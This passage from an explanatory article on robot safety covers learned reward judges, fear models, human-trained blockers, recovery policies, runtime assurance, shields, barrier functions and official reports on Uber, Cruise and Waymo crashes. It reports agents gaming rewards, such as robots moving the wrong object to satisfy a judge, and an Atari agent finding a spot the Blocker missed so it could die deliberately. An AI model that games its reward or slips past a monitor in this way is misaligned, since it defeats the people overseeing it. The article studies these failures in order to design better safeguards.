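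The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it can't be used for training directly on a physical robot. The program also has to know which objects the instruction names. The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object, but it wouldn't help with a judge that accepts the right object in the wrong place. It can also hide damage, because if a robot broke a vase on its way to the drawer, the program would restore the vase before the judge scored the attempt. Any penalty for side effects would have to be a separate term.

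Another repair uses a small classifier trained on true outcomes. For the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Many of these attempts came from policies that had trained against the learned judge or other rewards. Using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score worked about equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. Like the retrained classifier from 2018, this one was trained on examples of what robots do when they train against a judge. But it works for only one task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general judge.

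### How accurate does a judge need to be?

Robometer has also improved robots' performance. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in their robot-learning experiments, which included both data filtering and reinforcement learning. The harm a judge's errors can do depends on how the judge is used. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be more accurate when it is used in ways that optimize more strongly for a high score.

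Suppose that 1% of the mug robot's attempts fail in a way that the judge scores above every real success.

- **Filtering data.** The developer has 1,000 recorded attempts and keeps the 100 with the highest scores for imitation learning. All ten of the overrated failures get through, so they make up 10% of the new data. That's ten times their original share, but it can't get any worse without collecting more attempts.
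- **Choosing among attempts.** A robot can also generate several possible movements, use the judge to score the predicted result of each, and carry out the best. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is an overrated failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 candidates it is 63%, so a larger choice can make the robot less reliable.
- **Training.** Each round starts from the behaviour that the previous round favoured. If every round doubles the odds of an overrated failure, ten rounds multiply them by 1,024, and its share goes from 1% to about 91%.

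A judge used for filtering or choosing only has to rank whole attempts roughly correctly, which the best current judges do fairly well. Training also needs a score that falls reliably when the robot loses progress or puts something in the wrong place, and none of the judges that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested could provide one. They therefore suggest testing a judge first on recorded attempts, then on choosing between candidate actions and rejecting behaviour already known to be bad, and only after that using it for full training.

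A developer who still decides to train against a learned judge needs another way to measure the results. In the drawer experiment, even a perfectly accurate success rate did not show the increase in wrong-drawer failures, which Luo and colleagues saw only when they counted those failures separately.

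## Can a second model make a robot avoid danger in advance?

A reward model scores what has already happened, so its score can fall only once the mug has tipped. A danger model estimates the risk beforehand, so the robot can respond while the mug is still upright. Developers can use the estimate to change what the robot learns, or to overrule an action before the robot carries it out.

### Subtracting fear from the score

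Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a large penalty for a catastrophe does not always keep a robot away from it. They studied deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops visiting the states around it, so those states gradually disappear from its training data. As the network adjusts to the new data, its estimates for the old danger can drift until it rates the dangerous action highly again. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Lipton and colleagues compare it to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to keep avoiding them.

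Their remedy is a second network, F, with its own memory. Whenever an attempt ends in catastrophe, the program puts the last k states on a danger list, and it puts earlier states on a safe list. F learns to tell the two apart from batches that are half danger and half safe, however rare catastrophes have become. Its output, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within k steps. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the best discounted estimate for the next state, s′. "Intrinsic fear" subtracts a third term from that target:

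target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The number λ is the fear factor. If λ is 20 and F gives 0.3 for a mug near the edge of the table, the target drops by 6 points, even if the mug stays where it is.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy game in which an agent earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary agent quickly learned a good policy, but then began always walking towards the drop. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, k had to be larger, because with a small k, F sometimes rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling.

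Results were mixed on Atari video games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, the agent with the fear model learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent scored nothing. In Seaquest, the score rose but the death rate hardly changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a way to gain points by losing lives. If so, the penalty weight λ was too low to deter it.

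Unlike a potential-based bonus, these subtractions don't cancel out, so they can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, F is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, then the fear term lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and 2% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.01. The assumption that the best policy is rarely in danger suits a car that has no reason to go near a cliff. But the mug robot has to bring hot coffee close to somebody's hand on every good delivery, and a strong enough fear term could teach it to stop short.

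The half-and-half batches also make F overstate the danger. If 1% of the recorded states are danger states, balancing the batches multiplies the odds of danger by 99. A state that leads to a catastrophe one time in a hundred would then score about 0.5, so developers can't set λ as if F were a true probability.

### Learning from a person's stops

A fear model can learn only after some catastrophes have happened. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme meant to let an agent learn without causing any. A person watches every action the agent proposes and replaces the catastrophic ones before they take effect. The agent also loses points for proposing them. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and permanently replaces the person.

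Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up, with 4.5 hours of human oversight. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. They chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

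Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Agents can score more in that game by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, and the Blocker did not block it. As with the learned judges, training had led to inputs that the classifier got wrong. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate by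 a factor of 20.

The Blocker also has to stay on, because the agent still attempted about 12 catastrophes per thousand episodes after mastering Pong. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 3, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its top-ranked action. An agent that lost points for catastrophes without being blocked never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to the same forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described.

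The cost in human time is the main obstacle:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and watching it would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to such games in its current form.

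*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that many later systems for training real robots still rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second learned agent, trained alongside the robot's policy, but a human can still take over if needed.

### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

Blocking an action leaves open what the robot should do instead. If the mug is already tilting, holding still may spill it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy to do the task and another to get back to safety. A safety critic, which is a danger model for individual actions, decides which of them acts. It learns this quantity:

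Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (expected Q_risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the state already breaks a constraint, for example because a block has toppled, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ_risk makes distant violations count for less. In one simulated test, γ_risk was 0.8, and the recovery policy took over when the critic's score exceeded 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is six steps away, the score is about 0.26 and the task policy keeps control.

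The method works as follows:

1. Developers cause violations on purpose, for example by steering the robot into obstacles, and train the critic and the recovery policy on the recordings.
2. The task policy then starts learning and proposes an action at each step.
3. If the critic's score for that action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The program records what happened as the result of the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns what such proposals lead to.
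5. All three models keep learning from the new experience.

Without the fourth step, the robot rarely completed a simulated task in which it had to pull out one block without toppling the others.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy and build the constraint into that training through a penalty or a multiplier. In six simulated settings, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was 3 times as high, though each method had only three training runs.

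In the block task, at least 95% of the remaining violations happened with the recovery policy already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or didn't work. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human in such cases. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active when a violation occurred because the critic had not detected the danger, so this would not have helped.

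### Predicting what each action would do

A safety critic reduces its prediction of the future to one number. Newer systems often add a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that vision-language-action models trained by imitation do not represent the consequences of their actions and have no way to abstain. These models usually output a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, so the system can check each chunk before the robot starts moving.

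*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three options at each check, without needing a separate alarm to trigger the comparison. The robot can carry on with its planned chunk, move its camera and query the policy again, or plan a fresh grasp of the object. A world model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead for each option, a second network scores the predicted progress on the task, and the robot takes the option with the highest score.

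On five simulated tasks with the target either hidden behind a pillar or shifted by 4 cm, ForkCast raised success from 13.3% to 30.0% (from 8 of 60 attempts to 18), though the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The best fixed rule, always planning a fresh grasp, reached 21.7%. A version that tried every option in the simulator and picked the one with the most progress reached only 31.7%, so better predictions would have added little without better options. ForkCast also improved success on a physical two-armed robot. But it takes about 1.4 seconds to compute a choice, not counting the time to move the camera, which is too slow to catch a falling mug.

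ForkCast scores progress, so a quick route that knocks over a vase could still score highest. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm directly. Its policy already contains a small video model, which generates rough images of how the scene would look after the proposed chunk of movements. A separate network, Safe-Guard, estimates the risk from these images, the current camera views and the planned movements. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and tries again from there. The check adds 32 milliseconds.

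In 400 simulated trials, hazards such as collisions and dropped objects occurred in 27.0% of trials without Safe-Guard and 10.8% with it, and the robot did not complete fewer tasks. Backing away at random would also prevent some hazards. In a smaller test, random retreats at the same rate as Safe-Guard's lowered the hazard rate only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 10.0%. On a physical arm in scenes arranged to cause accidents, Safe-Guard reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

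Imagining the outcome helped most with objects that slip or fall. A geometric collision check, given the exact shape of every object, cut the number of trials with contacts from 52 to 11, but cut those with lost support only from 56 to 49. The check restricts where the arm may go, which doesn't stop a mug from sliding out of a loose grip. Safe-Guard cut the number of trials with lost support to 25.

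*Describe-Then-Act* (2026) trains a language model to predict outcomes in words from the policy's internal state and planned actions. This avoids the delay of generating video, and the success rate rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safer action

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested whether such models can pick the safest of several actions. A policy with some randomness can propose 16 different chunks from the same position. Bolla first used the simulator as a perfect world model, running the alternatives whenever the first chunk would cause a violation, such as tilting a carried object too far. On one set of tasks, this raised the share of safe attempts from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

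The learned critics did much worse. They distinguished dangerous moments from safe ones with an AUROC of up to 0.864, but a critic that received no information about the proposed action also scored 0.864. When the critics had to rank the 16 chunks at a single moment, their AUROC was 0.55 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. For the mug robot, such a critic could detect that the mug is close to the edge but not identify which movement would push it off.

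Safe-Guard did better at distinguishing actions. When Shan and colleagues swapped in an action chunk from a different situation, its balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points, so its verdict depended on the action. The difference probably comes from the training examples. Shan and colleagues deliberately altered movements to cause accidents, which gave them clear contrasts between safe and unsafe actions. Bolla's critics learned from one policy's own proposals, and only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals.

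A robot may not need to rank its options very well if it has a good way to retreat. Bolla also tested two simple fallbacks, lifting the arm straight up or moving it up and away from the nearest object. For the one policy tested this way, using these fallbacks without ranking the policy's other proposals achieved most of the safety gain. In 43% to 44% of the cases where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe, so choosing among them could not have helped. But the robot still relied on the exact simulator to predict when a fallback would be safer. On one set of tasks, an error of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of the full method's gain.

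### Where the examples of danger come from

All these models need examples of danger, and a safe robot produces few. Suppose the mug robot scalds someone once in 10,000 trips. Collecting 100 examples would take a million trips and injure 100 people. If the robot then became ten times safer, the next 100 examples would take ten million trips. World models have the same problem. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that world models trained mostly on successes represent failures as close to success, so the penalty stays low even after a mistake. It addresses this by training them on many failures, including pairs of similar attempts that ended differently.

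**Simulation** can provide examples of accidents without injuring anyone. Shan and colleagues' program introduces errors into an expert's movements, for example by opening the gripper slightly while it carries something. It can produce about 1,000 labelled examples in two and a half hours, but it covers only the accidents that someone thought to simulate. Of 7,392 hazardous examples, 126 involved a sharp object near a person's hand or an animal. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy was 75.9% on four tasks outside its training, compared with 92.1% on new examples from familiar tasks. Saunders and colleagues add that people are hard to simulate, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

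**Near misses** are more common than accidents and do no damage. A robot could learn something about falling mugs from one that wobbles and settles. But neither the fear model nor Safe-Guard treats a near miss as dangerous in itself. The fear model's program puts such states on the safe list if no catastrophe follows, so wobbling counts as risky only if other wobbles have ended in a fall. Developers can set a wider margin, but they then have to know in advance which near misses matter. Shan and colleagues, for example, counted any sharp object within 5 cm of an animal as a hazard.

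**Human stops** turn a likely accident into a training example before anyone gets hurt, but only if the person recognises the danger and reacts in time. Nobody finds out what would have happened without the stop, so an unnecessary stop looks the same in the data as one that prevented a scald. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could save time by taking breaks while the robot is in familiar situations. The program that calls the person back would then have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe in time, without any examples of it.

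## What can hand-written safety routines guarantee?

A danger model needs examples of danger, but a programmer who already knows that an arm shouldn't swing at full speed beside a person can write a rule against it before anyone gets hurt. Some rules come with a mathematical proof that a robot obeying them will never enter a forbidden state, but the proof depends on assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and the surroundings. Official records of three road accidents show what happens when the assumptions behind a safety routine are false.

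### Limits, stops and scripted recoveries

The simplest routine caps a number. Code between the policy and the motors can reduce any command above 0.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s, or cut the power when the arm meets too much resistance. This works whatever the policy does. A speed cap also helps more than it might seem to, because braking distance grows with the square of speed:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

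An arm that can slow down at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s but only 2.5 cm from 0.5 m/s. If the system takes a tenth of a second to react, the arm travels another 10 cm at the higher speed and 5 cm at the lower one.

An emergency stop is a rule with one response, which helps only when stopping is safe. A robot carrying a full mug may spill it by stopping suddenly, and a sudden stop on a busy road can cause a crash. In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating hard braking by cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In a later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise acknowledged that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

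A scripted recovery specifies what the robot does after a fault. If the gripper closes on nothing, for example, the script might open it, back the arm up by 10 cm and take a new picture. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), vision-language-action models can't consistently recover from failures by themselves, so something else has to supply these responses. But a script works only if the programmer expected the cause of the fault. If the gripper missed because somebody had knocked the camera out of line, the robot will miss again in the same way, and will keep trying unless another rule limits the number of attempts.

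### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

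This is a form of runtime assurance called a Simplex architecture. When the system is about to violate a safety rule, a monitor switches control from the primary controller, which can be a pilot or a neural network, to a simpler, verified backup. Verifying the backup doesn't get harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. This is especially useful when a developer keeps retraining a robot's policy.

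The monitor has to switch before the robot breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where the rule currently holds, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep it that way. For a vehicle heading straight for a wall, the boundary of the safe set is

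highest safe speed = √(2 × maximum deceleration × distance to the wall)

If the mug robot can brake at 2 m/s², it may travel at 2 m/s when it is a metre from the wall, but only at 1 m/s when it is 25 cm away.

For most machines, no such formula is available. The monitor can instead simulate what would happen if the backup took over now. If the simulated path satisfies the rule and ends in a state that the machine can hold indefinitely, the primary controller keeps running. For a wheeled robot, that state can be standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup plan might end with it circling. Stopping also doesn't work for a robot arm holding a tilted mug, because the coffee would still pour out.

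Engineers must also limit false alarms, because people switch off a system that interferes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. The requirements for the F-16 system therefore put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system doesn't act during landing or mid-air refuelling. It also doesn't act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because faulty navigation data could cause it to roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground.

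To decide how late the system could act, researchers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Waiting that long reduces unnecessary manoeuvres but leaves less room for errors in the altitude data or the simulation.

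### Shielding: blocking actions that could break a rule

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, the mug robot shouldn't open its gripper until something is supporting the mug. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a notation that adds terms like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In one of their examples, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

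A program turns the rule into a shield:

1. It converts the rule into a small diagram that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open.
2. It combines this diagram with a simplified model of the surroundings, which gives every possible result of each action.
3. It treats the combination as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It then finds the states from which the robot can obey the rule forever.
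4. While the robot is running, the shield blocks any action that could take it out of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. After the inflow switch changes position, it must stay there for three steps. Suppose the tank can lose up to a litre per step while the inflow is closed. If three litres are left, closing the inflow could empty the tank before the inflow can open again. The shield therefore blocks that action, even though the tank isn't close to empty and might lose less than a litre per step.

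A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions at each step, or it can check the learner's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. In one test, a simulated robot had to visit several areas of a small grid without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded robot obeyed the rules throughout training and tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest score. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

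With a shield, developers don't have to choose a penalty weight, because the robot can't take the forbidden action, however much reward it would bring. A shield also avoids the Blocker's weakness with unfamiliar situations, because the program that builds it checks every state in its model.

But someone has to supply the model, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach. The grid worlds came with exact models. In a test on the Atari game Seaquest, the program read the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. Their proof guarantees that the robot won't break the rule unless something happens that the model excludes.

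### Barrier functions: slowing down before the limit

A robot's speed can take any value, so it is often impractical to list the allowed actions. A control barrier function deals with this by tightening the limit gradually as the robot gets closer to danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe safety with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person and d is the distance between them in metres, then

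h = d − 0.5

A crude filter could allow any speed until h reached zero and then demand an instant stop. The barrier condition instead limits how quickly h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. The general definition also allows certain increasing functions of h in place of α × h. If the person stands still, h falls at the robot's approach speed, so the approach speed must not exceed α × h. The table shows the speed limits when α is 1 per second.

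| Distance to the person | h | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | Approach at up to 1 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | Approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | No approach |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | Back away at 0.1 m/s or faster |

A robot that starts 1.5 m away and always approaches at the highest allowed speed will be 0.87 m away after one second, 0.64 m after two and 0.55 m after three. It gets ever closer to 0.5 m but never reaches it. A theorem by Ames and colleagues covers the general case. If h is a barrier function, a system that starts in the safe set will stay there under any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition. The condition also makes the robot return if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set, as the last row of the table shows.

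A safety filter applies this condition to whatever the policy commands. It finds the command u that minimises

(u − the policy's command)²

while obeying the barrier condition. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) describes such filters as changing the original command as little as necessary. Suppose the mug robot is 0.7 m from a person, and its policy commands 0.6 m/s towards the person and 0.8 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone.

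The engineer must also choose an α that the robot's brakes can handle. A robot following the speed limit exactly must decelerate at α² × h. At 1.5 m with α = 1, this is a gentle 1 m/s². With α = 3, the robot could approach at 3 m/s but would have to brake at 9 m/s², which would spill the coffee even if the wheels could grip. If none of the robot's available commands satisfies the condition, h is not a valid barrier function for that robot, and the theorem doesn't apply.

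### A correct proof about the wrong distance

Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too far. When the robot is 0.5 m from the person, the sensor reads 0.8 m, and the filter still allows an approach at 0.3 m/s. The robot stops only when the reading falls to 0.5 m, at a true distance of 0.2 m. The filter has met the condition at every moment and the proof is correct, but the proof guarantees only that the measured distance will not fall below 0.5 m.

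Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for a known range of errors. If the sensor is never off by more than 0.3 m, setting h = d − 0.8 keeps the true distance above 0.5 m. But when the reading is accurate, the robot will stop 0.8 m away, possibly too far to hand over the coffee. Even the original 0.5 m rule would need an exception for the handover, and the engineer would have to define when it applies.

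People also move, and a distance rule controls only the robot. If someone 0.7 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.8 m/s to satisfy the condition, which it can't do if its back is against a kitchen counter.

A robot can obey a safety rule and still fail at its task. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety (bad things don't happen) from liveness (good things eventually do). Suppose a person stands directly between the mug robot and the table, and the policy always commands the robot to go straight ahead. The filter will slow the robot until it stops in front of the person, but won't steer it around them. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted stopping points, and cases where a filter makes a machine repeat the same loop or drift away without limit.

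### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

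| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
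| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

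When the software first detected her, the car was about 110 m from the point of impact and travelling at 44 mph. At the software's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 28 m once the brakes were fully on. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 m away.

A second routine then delayed any response. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow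 the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her, and the four seconds lost to changing classifications mattered more than the delay. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking within those limits as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

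The last protection was the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

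The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

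Several assumptions failed together: that a new classification meant a new object, that people would cross at crosswalks, and that an attentive driver would respond during the one-second delay. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's system available during tests and brought back the second operator. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

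### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her. Once it had stopped, a routine designed to reduce danger after a collision made things worse.

According to Cruise's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the routine could either keep the car in place or move it out of traffic, depending on factors such as who was involved, which part of the car they hit and how serious the collision seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 mph, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She survived with serious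 injuries.

The article summarises an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found two more errors. The software didn't recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had less reason to move. It also briefly detected the woman's legs but neither classified nor tracked her, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car finally stopped.

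Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The routine in effect relied on nobody being there after a side impact, and its information about the impact was wrong. In a Simplex system, this routine would be the backup controller, so switching to it sooner would not have helped. The F-16 engineers' first requirement, to do no harm, applies to this kind of response.

Cruise filed the recall five weeks after the crash. It covered 950 units of driverless software, from versions going back to October 2021. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

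### Waymo in Phoenix: a pole with a low damage score

Waymo's case did much less harm but shows how several conditions can combine. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Nobody was hurt. The Robot Report gives the car's speed as 8 mph.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) quotes Waymo's description of the defect. A collision could happen only if all of these were true:

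- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The software had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

The name suggests that a damage score estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs an estimate like this because it should brake for a pole but not for a drifting plastic bag. The routine depended on the score being right for a pole or, failing that, on the map or a nearby object keeping the car away, but all three failed in the alley.

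Waymo corrected both the score and the map. The recall covered software from before 29 May and maps from before 4 June (NHTSA, 2024), so corrected versions of both existed within two weeks of the crash. It applied to 672 vehicles, the entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

Waymo has had to correct its software for other unusual objects too. In December 2023, one of its cars made contact with a pickup truck being towed backwards, after wrongly predicting how the truck would move (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. That recall covered software that predated a November 2024 release.

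### Quick repairs and unlisted failures

The accidents also show why engineers value hand-written rules. Investigators could find the rule or classification that led to each crash, and the company could change it and test the new version on the same events. This is much harder with a learned model, as the effort to find and fix Robometer's fault with the drawers showed.

But outsiders can inspect a rule only if the company gives them the information. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

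A rule also depends on its inputs. The Cruise routine might have worked if the software had classified the impact correctly, and Waymo's might have if the damage score had been higher. An engineer can prove that a kitchen robot will stay 0.5 m from anything its software identifies as a person, but a learned model usually makes that identification. If the model mistakes a child under a blanket for a cushion, the robot could come closer than 0.5 m to the child without breaking the rule.

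Hand-written rules work best for hazards that an engineer can describe by distance, speed or force, when the sensor errors have a known limit and the robot has a safe state to return to. A robot arm moving too fast near a person meets these conditions fairly well. Most engineers probably wouldn't have listed the hazard of a car dragging somebody underneath it after a second collision. A learned danger model might recognise some hazards that nobody listed, but it offers no comparable guarantee.

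In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle used for deep-sea research. Something departed from the plan on 192 of them (43%), but the vehicle aborted only 24 missions. Hardware, software, the environment and human error all contributed substantially, and none caused most of the failures. Rules that covered only hardware faults would have missed many of the other failures.

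The records don't show how many of these failures the engineers had prepared for, so we can't tell from them how often a robot meets a failure that nobody listed. Onboard software and human operators both helped resolve problems, and the published totals don't separate their contributions. The causes are also somewhat uncertain, because two language models sorted the reports and their results differed on 123 of 387 classifications, which Thierauf and Scheutz then settled by hand.

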